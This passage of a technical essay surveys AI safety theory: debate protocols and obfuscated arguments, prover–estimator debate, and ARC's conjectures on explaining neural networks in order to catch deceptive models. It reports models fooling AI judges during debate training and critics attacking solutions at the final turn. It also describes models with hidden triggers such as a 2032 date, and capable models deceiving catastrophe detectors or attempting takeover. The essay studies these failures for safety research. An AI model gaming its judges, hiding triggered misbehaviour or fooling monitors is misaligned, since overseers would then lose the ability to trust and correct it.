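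Kaneko's theorem does not imply that developers could recover a deceptive model's trigger in the same way, because his defender needs examples labelled by whether they are triggers. In deceptive alignment, every training label can reward good behaviour, and the rule for when to misbehave comes from how the model generalises beyond those labels. Rerunning the training procedure would then give the developers another model, but they would have no labels for checking whether it has the same rule.

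## How a counterexample to AI debate led to a conditional proof

ARC defined its backdoor game before anyone proved a theorem about it. Debate, another proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can't check, developed in a different order. Its designers began with an analogy to complexity theory, and experiments with human debaters then produced a counterexample. Several years later, theorists proved that debate works for arguments that meet a condition that excludes the counterexample.

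In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other. The systems are given a question or a proposed action and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent looking for flaws.

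Suppose an AI has made a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that one function now returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, and the opponent disputes a single call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the documentation describes a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed, rather than read the whole program.

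The analogy to complexity theory works similarly. Suppose Alice claims that White can force a win in a board game. With 10 legal moves per turn and 40 turns left, the game could continue in 10^40 ways. But if Alice plays White and Bob plays Black, the judge sees only one of them and checks who won. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when her claim is true. This way, a judge with polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. But perfect play may require unlimited computing power.

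### One false step in a thousand

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Much as in ARC's game, the researchers changed the rules when debaters found ways to exploit them. Dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims. Dishonest debaters then used ambiguous words and settled on a meaning later, so the researchers let opponents question the dishonest debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. Eventually the debaters found a tactic that the researchers could not prevent. A dishonest debater could often give a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody could locate.

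A debater can build such an argument using a method from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, but an opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't say which. The debater then splits each claim again using new statements, worded so that a true claim always gives two true steps and a false claim gives one true step and one false step.

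After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps, and exactly one is false. A randomly chosen step is therefore 99.9% likely to be true. A judge who checks 20 random steps has about a 2% chance of finding the false one, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. Ten more rounds would give about a million steps, and a judge who checked 20 of them would find the false one about once in 50,000 attempts.

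The honest debater may be certain that F is false and still be unable to say where the error lies. For example, a fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. An opponent who could always tell which half of this claim was false could use that ability to factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on such factoring being infeasible.

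Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this argument because it looks so unlike an honest one. They could not find such a difference in the physics debates, where they believe a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. Honest arguments in those debates were also long, and one error could ruin them. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument in which nearly every step that anyone checks is correct. One debater says it is sound, and the other says there must be a flaw somewhere.

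This is a stronger kind of counterexample than most of ARC's, because people actually produced the bad arguments. It also greatly lowered the researchers' expectations of debate. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, the judge can trust conclusions only in MA, the class of problems with proofs that can be written out and checked in polynomial time with the help of random choices. They thought a judge could still rely on arguments small enough to search for a single flaw, and on arguments robust enough to fail only if they contain many flaws.

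### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed the option of short arguments. Alice writes out her argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob checks the steps and points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that one. Alice needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the computation. A person giving feedback on a contract would read the same number of sentences whether it had 10 pages or 1,000.

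The theorem also covers judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates this version of the protocol. At each step, Alice gives the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. Both debaters contribute to a random number that decides the bit, so neither can control it. If Bob disputes a probability, the verifier estimates it from repeated judgments. The number of judgments is constant but very large. The formula gives about 20 million even if an error in the judge's probabilities changes the final answer's probability by no more than the size of that error. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* comes with a version of this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

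The main limitation is that somebody has to write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may solve a problem in a short computation whose human-readable version is far too long to produce. If the readable version squares the number of steps, for instance, a million steps become a trillion. The debaters could then explore only part of the argument, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

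### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, removed the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws an answer using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches hers.
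2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. She breaks the current claim into q subclaims. Both players already know the rule for combining the subclaims' answers.
4. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
5. The computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
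6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players return to step 2.

After d rounds, a human judgment replaces the computer's draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains in steps 2 to 6. The stakes rise each round, so the human judgment counts the most.

Suppose a claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of 40%. Alice says this is too low. If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%, he has contradicted himself, and Alice gains 0.5 on average (before adjusting for the stakes). If they still imply 40%, at least one of them must be wrong, so Alice picks the worst one and continues. Bob can delay, but eventually he has to contradict himself or be judged by the human.

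An obfuscated argument no longer helps Alice, even if Bob can't find the flaw. Suppose she supports a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. This agrees with his view that the main claim is certainly false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. If she then picks a subclaim at random and says that 90% is too low, the judge finds it true nine times out of ten. She gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, so her average gain is zero.

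The general proof resembles the argument about pseudorandom generators. If Alice can gain from Bob's probabilities, her strategy provides a test that distinguishes them from the truth. The proof starts with Bob giving every combination the same probability and uses each successful test to correct him slightly. After a limited number of corrections, no test built from Alice's strategy has more than a small advantage. The proof needs no hardness assumption, but nobody could run the procedure in practice because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find him some other way.

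### The theorem

The theorem has two halves, completeness and soundness. Both use a number ρ (rho), which measures how easily small errors in the subclaims can overturn the main claim.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can answer the question and every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions, and that her way of breaking them down meets the stability condition on all but a fraction γ. She then has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does, on all but a fraction 2γ of questions.
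- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, some Bob holds her average reward to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Bob's strategy is a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²) that can call on Alice's strategy, where n is the length of the question.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest Alice who meets the conditions on every question earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, a good enough Bob limits her to about 0.0031 plus η. So Alice earns more by being honest if η is small enough.

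Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a statement about equilibrium. Alice commits to a strategy, and Bob then plays a near-best response. If the conditions hold on nearly all questions and Alice's strategy is close to optimal, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly.

Under the soundness result, Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's, but the factors in the bound can be large. To guarantee 95% correct answers in this example, ε has to be 1% and η 1/25,600, which makes 1/η² about 655 million. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) contributes another factor of about a billion. The computation Bob actually needs may be much lower, since this is only an upper bound. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds research on debate, lists as an open problem whether one of these factors can be removed.

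### What the stability condition excludes

A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The table gives ρ for three arguments with 99 subclaims each.

| Rule for the main claim | True subclaims | How many must turn out false to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subclaims must be true | 99 | 1 | 99 |
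| Most subclaims must be true | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Most subclaims must be true | 66 | 17 | About 3.9 |

In the last row, suppose each subclaim is that a particular study is sound and supports the same drug. To make the drug look ineffective, Bob would have to greatly lower his probabilities for many of the studies, which would give Alice large errors to point out.

The first row shows why Alice needs stability even when she is honest. All 99 subclaims are true, so the main claim is true. Bob can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is about 99% likely to be true. These probabilities are consistent with his false view of the main claim, and even an Alice who knows every answer can catch him only in errors of 1 percentage point. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities if exactly one subclaim were false. The protocol can't distinguish the two cases, so it doesn't try to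 resolve either.

The condition excludes the counterexample, but it also excludes honest arguments that look like it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the soundness half holds even for unstable arguments. They also think people should distrust any argument that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. This seems reasonable for evidence from medical studies, but it rules out ordinary mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. For mathematical arguments, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

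Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The theorem requires only one stable argument for each question, and training should lead Alice to use it. But she might know the answer to a question and have only an unstable argument for it.

The definition in the original preprint was based on changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others), which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found the mistake and corrected it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

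### A simpler protocol and a matching limit

The corrected definition is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists already used to study how many inputs a program must read. Li, Xun and colleagues used this equivalence in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) to design a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem.

Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates ρ from the combining rule and her answers, and she loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches one the judge can check directly.

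Suppose Alice argues that a majority of studies support a claim, and says that two thirds do. If there is no such majority, at least half of all studies don't support the claim, so she must be wrong about at least one sixth of all studies. Bob picks a study at random from her two thirds and has at least a 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4 chance of picking one she is wrong about.

In general, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim in each round, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are false. Correcting every subclaim Alice is wrong about would overturn her conclusion. Bob's weights add up to at least 1 on any set of subclaims whose correction would do this, and to at most ρ overall, so the false subclaims carry at least 1/ρ of the total weight.

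The chance of catching a false claim over d rounds is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false claim at least 95% of the time. With 99 subclaims per round, the complete three-round argument has 99³, or about 970,000, final steps.

This theorem is stronger in two ways. It holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Bob's strategy also works against every Alice, so he doesn't have to adapt to each one. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier.

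They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge is a black box, meaning the players can learn the judge's answers only by asking. If every breakdown in an argument has sensitivity at least ρ, a checker making m queries can distinguish a true conclusion from a false one with an advantage of at most m/ρ^d. The logic argument above has two halves at each of its ten levels, so ρ^d is 2^10, or 1,024. To be right 95% of the time, a checker would need at least 922 queries.

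The 2020 counterexample showed that the known forms of debate failed on such arguments, while this result covers every black-box protocol. But debaters may know more about a problem than they could learn by asking the judge, and the result does not rule out protocols that use this knowledge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) used such knowledge to construct proofs with a single AI and no opponent. Their proofs work for computations that consult human judgment, provided that the judgments have a certain algebraic structure or the computation is robust to errors in a few of them. Li and colleagues doubt that methods relying on a full description of the judge will carry over to human judges, because these methods would essentially require reading the code behind a person's judgment.

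### The judge and the training

Both protocols assume that the judge answers the final small questions correctly. Irving points out that systematic human bias could cause a failure before training becomes relevant. If people reliably misjudge a certain kind of small question, the complete argument would give the wrong answer, and a debate that explores it efficiently would reach the same wrong answer sooner. Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because Holland and colleagues show that a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information unrelated to the question.

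AISI researchers have tried to list everything else that a safety case would need. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and colleagues (2025) combine debate with a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that training explores enough strategies to find the winning ones. They think this would give an AI the right training objective. To make the AI behave well, developers would also have to keep training it during use, and even then the argument covers only settings where no single mistake is disastrous. AISI considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way. Debate may also fail to bring out knowledge that can't be justified by an argument people can follow, which is close to ARC's reason for thinking that debate would not solve ELK.

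Early evidence on whether training finds the right strategies is mixed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in a version of prover–estimator debate about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training barely changed the prover. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that an equilibrium that exists in theory can be hard to reach by training.

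A simpler form of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using another language model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy, closing about 45% of the gap to training with the correct answers.

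However, the critic learned to fool the judge too. It wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers had to limit the length of its visible critiques because accuracy collapsed without a limit, but the limit might also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle but real error. A judge that can be fooled is a serious departure from the theorems, which treat the judge as a fixed source of correct answers.

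Other experiments suggest that the judge's ability and the number of rounds both matter. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate worked better than hearing from a single AI only when the judge was capable enough. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) reports that extra rounds made it harder for debaters to win by exploiting the judge, but that optimising both debaters worked no better than optimising one against a fixed critic.

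In July 2026, *Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* described critics that agreed with a solution, then attacked it in their final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even as the solutions kept improving. The researchers suggest penalising critics for objections that the other side can show to be spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They don't yet know whether such changes will produce a robust protocol or only expose subtler failures.

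## Conjectures about explaining neural networks as the missing assumption

Debate relies on arguments that people can follow, but ARC is looking for explanations of neural networks that only a computer has to read. Such an explanation would be a string of bits, perhaps as long as the network, that a program could use to calculate how often the network behaves dangerously. The plan works only if these explanations exist and somebody can find them. ARC has stated both conditions as conjectures, which are the best candidates so far for the assumption that the ELK game lacks.

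### Too unlikely to be chance

Nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for some digits to appear more often than others. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits, they would expect to find an explanation. This is an example of what Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits, which are networks of logic gates. If a circuit does something surprising, there should be a short deductive argument that explains it.

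This is still too vague to prove or refute. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, by Eric Neyman, proposed a precise version for reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program V, the verifier, that reads a circuit together with a string π and either accepts or rejects, such that:

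- For every circuit with property P, some π makes V accept, and the length of this π is polynomial in the size of the circuit.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

With n = 10, the circuit has 30 input bits. If the last 10 are zeros, the other 20 can take 2^20 values, so there are about a million relevant inputs. In a circuit that behaved like a random shuffle, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in 10 zeros. One would expect about 1,024 hits. The chance of none at all is

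(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^−1024,

or roughly 1 in 10^445.

Some circuits have property P anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and anyone who sees the row of NOT gates understands why it never produces a hit. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure that a string of manageable length can describe. For n = 10 the string is unnecessary, because a computer can try all million inputs. For n = 100 there are about 10^60 inputs to try, although a random circuit of the kind ARC suggests has only a million gates.

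The verifier has to make some mistakes. Suppose a 30-bit circuit leaves its first 10 bits alone and scrambles the other 20. When the last 10 bits are zeros, the scrambled part has only 1,024 possible inputs, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of a hit, so about 37% of such circuits have no hits by chance. These circuits may have no further structure for π to describe. V must therefore accept "the first 10 bits never change" as a sufficient explanation, so it will also accept the other 63%, which do have hits.

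If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That is the claim that whenever the "yes" answers to some kind of question have short, checkable proofs, the "no" answers do too, and most complexity theorists doubt it. To see the connection, take any circuit F with a one-bit output. Build a reversible circuit that returns its input (x, y, z) unchanged if F(x) = 1, and otherwise flips every bit of z. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when F(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when F never outputs 1. Short proofs of this for every such F would give NP = coNP. (ARC's footnote has the condition the wrong way round, but the conclusion is right.)

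A false acceptance rate of up to 1% would be far too high for a safety test. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption about translating one NP problem into another, a verifier with this error rate could be turned into one that wrongly accepts only a fraction ε of circuits, but the bound on its running time may grow exponentially in 1/ε. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. A supporter of the conjecture replied that the amplified version also seemed plausible, so deriving it would do little to lower their confidence.

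ARC expects that if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out circuits that have property P by luck. A disproof would also be hard, because the conjecture holds if NP = coNP, so refuting it would prove P ≠ NP. The conjecture would therefore have to remain an assumption for a long time, as hardness assumptions in cryptography normally do.

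### Two earlier versions

ARC arrived at this wording by a process much like the builder–breaker game, with definitions in place of training strategies. The first version used circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the coincidence was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. ARC found two flaws. Under some natural ways of drawing a random circuit, most deep circuits give the same output on every input, so the coincidence isn't surprising. A verifier could also satisfy the conjecture without explaining anything, by ignoring π, running the circuit on a few random inputs, and accepting if every output is 1.

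In the next version, circuits mapped 2n bits to n bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a circuit may output all zeros so rarely that nobody would find an example by trying inputs. But random circuits still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to fix this, since cryptographers conjecture that random reversible circuits of moderate depth are hard to tell from random permutations.

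ARC would revise the statement again if someone found a clever sampling method that satisfied it. It thinks an uninteresting reason is more likely to make the conjecture true than false. These counterexamples were easier to judge than most of those in the ELK game, because anyone can check that a sampling verifier meets the two conditions.

### A version for neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace the circuits. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise an unusual pattern across many inputs would not be surprising.

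Whether the outputs are nearly independent depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Its average output on standard normal inputs is about 0.40. Because of this shared positive average, two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have a correlation of 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, and eventually nearly 1. A deep ReLU network therefore responds to almost every input in much the same way, which was also the flaw in ARC's first random circuits.

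Subtracting 0.40 from every neuron's output solves the problem. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and keeps shrinking towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, with suitably scaled weights, the correlations shrink to 0 if and only if the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero. They propose using such networks in the conjecture, with a different coincidence: that no input in some set makes all the network's outputs negative.

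The theorem shows only that these networks are a reasonable place to ask whether explanations exist, not that they do. It also requires width to grow exponentially with depth for most activation functions, and it relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width. If the conjecture is true, Dunbar and Aaronson would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that people should expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models. Either inference would still require an argument that what holds for random networks also holds for trained ones.

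### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in trained networks because they, too, do something very unlikely, which is to predict their training data far better than a random network would. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why it doesn't look for a proof of this. A proof has to bound every way in which parts of the network might interact, including interactions that make no difference in practice. With a large network, the worst-case bounds add up until the guarantee is useless. ARC would instead assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, make a best guess on that basis, and revise it when someone points out more.

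ARC judges such an explanation by adding the bits of surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once one has it. Its worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs, which outputs TRUE on all 256 input combinations. If each output were a coin flip, this would be 256 bits of surprise.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise in the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
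|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which usually gives TRUE | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row explains everything, because one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, and one of two opposites is always true. This explanation is a proof, but explanations don't have to be proofs. A good explanation of a scrambling function might be that its output looks random. If the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection used to make the circuit, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

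### Matching random sampling

More recently, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has used a simpler test of an explanation, whether it helps a program estimate a network's average output. The usual method is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a program with a good explanation can always do at least as well as this sampling, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle.

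Let M be a type of network, and let θ be the parameters of a particular one. The network takes a context c, which sets the question, and a random input x. The principle is that every M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π about as long as θ or shorter, such that for any tolerance ε:

1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the network's output:

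   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

3. G is mechanistic, meaning roughly that it reasons from the network's structure and does not generalise from examples.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs meets the first two conditions. The conjecture includes contexts because an earlier version without them was trivial, since π could contain the answer and G could copy it. If c has 100 bits, π is far too short to list 2^100 answers.

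A circuit with 100 input bits illustrates why ARC believes the principle. Its average output is 0.49, but a naive calculation gives 0.5. Sampling would reveal the difference after about 10,000 runs. The difference might arise because different gates reuse the same inputs, in which case π can include this fact and G can use it to correct the calculation. Or perhaps only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Then π only needs to list the 10 bits, and G can try every combination.

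A developer can't use an explanation that nobody can find, so ARC has a second version, called "train and explain". It requires that every training algorithm T have an explaining algorithm E that takes about as much computation as T, receives the same random choices, and produces π as T produces the network. The error bound is then an average over training runs as well as contexts. This might double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

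The explaining algorithm tracks training because the structure of a finished network can be hard to find, as the results on undetectable backdoors show. ARC hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

### What "mechanistic" means

The third condition has no formal definition. ARC usually illustrates it with a program that runs a network on 100 inputs and gets a 1 each time, with no explanation of why. A sampling program would estimate the network's average output as 1. A mechanistic program with a default estimate of 0 would change its estimate only for the 100 inputs it ran. If there are 2^20 possible inputs, it would answer 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, because it has no reason to assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

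A mechanistic program may use random numbers to choose what to examine, as long as it doesn't assume that what it leaves unexamined is similar. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) said that ARC's researchers can now confidently classify most methods as mechanistic or not, but cannot yet give a definition that lets anyone else do so. This is a serious weakness in a conjecture that is supposed to support a reduction. Without the third condition, ordinary sampling satisfies the principle and the conjecture is trivial.

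### Results for random and trained networks

ARC has proved a case of the principle for simple networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes its averages, correlations and higher-order statistics, without running any samples through the network. For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best method takes time proportional to n/ε² when the permitted error ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions.

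They also tested the method on networks with ReLU activations. At width 256, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, though the theory predicts it would outperform sampling again at greater width.

The results for rare events matter most for safety. Estimating a probability from N samples does worse than always guessing zero once the true probability falls below 1/N. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than the 1/N limit for that many samples.

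Trained networks are much harder to explain, even very small ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. A 10-parameter network is enough for lists of two numbers. ARC calculated from its weights that it fails about once in 13,000 tries, which closely matches its measured error rate. ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter network for lists of three numbers. For a 432-parameter network that handles ten numbers, ARC has worked out what several neurons do but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. It says that doing so would be a major breakthrough.

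Hilton also described experiments on estimating the probability of outputs rarer than 1 in 100,000 in language models with one to four layers. The best of ARC's methods that used the models' internal activity did better than naive sampling but worse than black-box methods that deliberately sampled inputs more likely to produce the rare output. So far, the advantage that ARC expects from understanding a network's structure has appeared mainly in networks with no learned structure.

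### From a missed deception to a failed conjecture

ARC hopes to use such estimates to train safer models. Developers would build a catastrophe detector, perhaps from several AI systems that investigate what a model has done. They would then search for a distribution of inputs on which the model sets off the detector as often as possible, and train the model to set it off less often. Doing this by sampling would be extremely slow when catastrophes are rare, so an estimator would supply the probabilities instead.

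Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers who write fake newspapers from 2032 may get some detail wrong, and the model will detect the mistake. With a good estimator, they could randomise the details they are unsure of. They would need only a distribution that includes some convincing newspapers, and they would not have to know which ones those are.

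One could try to turn this plan into a reduction along these lines:

1. Developers train a model and run the explaining algorithm alongside. They deploy the model because the estimator puts its probability of catastrophe near zero.
2. The model is deceptive, and does something catastrophic on a fraction p of inputs.
3. The detector recognises these catastrophes, so it would fire with probability at least p.
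4. The estimate was therefore too low by about p.
5. If this is more than the matching sampling principle allows, the principle is false.

If the argument worked, any deceptive model that got past the developers would refute the principle, just as any successful attack on the encryption scheme gives a distinguisher for its generator. But several of its steps have gaps.

The no-coincidence conjecture couldn't replace the matching sampling principle in step 5. Suppose developers deployed a model only when a verifier V accepted an explanation of why the model never causes a catastrophe. The conjecture limits how often V wrongly accepts *random* circuits, and a trained model is not a random circuit, so V could accept every deceptive model that training produced without making the conjecture false.

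One commenter on ARC's post saw a version of this problem and thought ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the concrete result it wants, or is even equivalent to it. They sketched a conjecture about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which the surprising property is that the transformer predicts text well. This conjecture is closer to ARC's goal, but it still limits false acceptances only among random transformers. ARC treats its own conjecture mainly as a test of its belief that explanations exist. If the conjecture were false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change direction.

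### A detector that the model can fool

Step 3 assumes that the detector recognises every catastrophe. A model more capable than the detector could make a catastrophic result look harmless, as in the SmartVault plan that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. The estimator could then correctly calculate that the detector almost never fires, and the developers would deploy a deceptive model even though no conjecture had failed. They need a detector with access to what the model knows, and getting that access is again the ELK problem.

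ARC's answer is mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, the owner would first install cameras good enough that the model could fool them only deliberately. An explanation would then describe why the cameras normally show a diamond. If they showed one for a different reason, an anomaly detector would flag the case, and training would penalise the model for these flags as well as for detected catastrophes. The reduction would then also have to assume that whenever a model fools the cameras, the explanation of the footage differs recognisably from the usual one.

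Nobody has stated this assumption precisely. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account, Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher Mike Winer writes that no one has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it. He cannot explain how it would work and has the impression that nobody else at ARC can either, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it studies why models perform well in training.

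Christiano suggested a partial substitute in the comments under *Returning to ARC* (2026). ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to take over, but one could ask it how likely something is to look horribly wrong after an investigation. This probability should rise sharply once the model begins an attempt. That doesn't help if the model takes over in a way no investigation would reveal. One could then ask what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks the answer would give ARC most of what it wants, but he calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

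### Failures too rare for the bound

Even with a perfect detector, step 5 fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose there is one context and the detector fires with probability p = 10^−12. The variance of its output is also about 10^−12, so the principle allows an error of ε × 10^−6.

| Computation available, in runs of the network (1/ε²) | Error the principle allows |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^−9 |
| 10^9 | 3 × 10^−11 |
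| 10^12 | 10^−12 |
| 10^14 | 10^−13 |

Given time for a million runs, an estimator that always answered zero would be off by only 10^−12, a thousandth of the permitted error. The bound starts to rule out this answer only at about 10^12 runs. With that many runs, developers could expect to see about one catastrophe just by testing the model on random inputs.

The gap follows from the principle's wording, because the reduction uses only the time and error bounds, and sampling meets both. To catch rarer deceptions, the reduction would need a conjecture that mechanistic estimators *beat* sampling by some definite factor on the models that matter.

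ARC's principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some quantities depend on so much unstructured detail that no method could do much better. But ARC thinks an estimator that matches sampling on every network should far surpass it on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. For example, suppose a catastrophe detector fires only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. An estimator that used this structure could measure each condition separately, with about 3 million samples in all, and multiply the results to get 10^−18. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 runs.

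This is a good reason to hope for more than the principle guarantees, but a proof couldn't use it as a bound. The results of Wu and colleagues support the hope for random networks, but nobody has shown how large the advantage would be for trained ones.

### An average can hide one bad case

The principle limits the average error, so it permits large errors in a few contexts. Suppose the average squared error over a million contexts is 10^−12, as it would be if most estimates were off by about one in a million. A single context could account for all of it, with a squared error of 10^−6, which means an estimate off by one in a thousand. An estimator could therefore miss a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in that context, 1,000 times larger than the error the average suggests.

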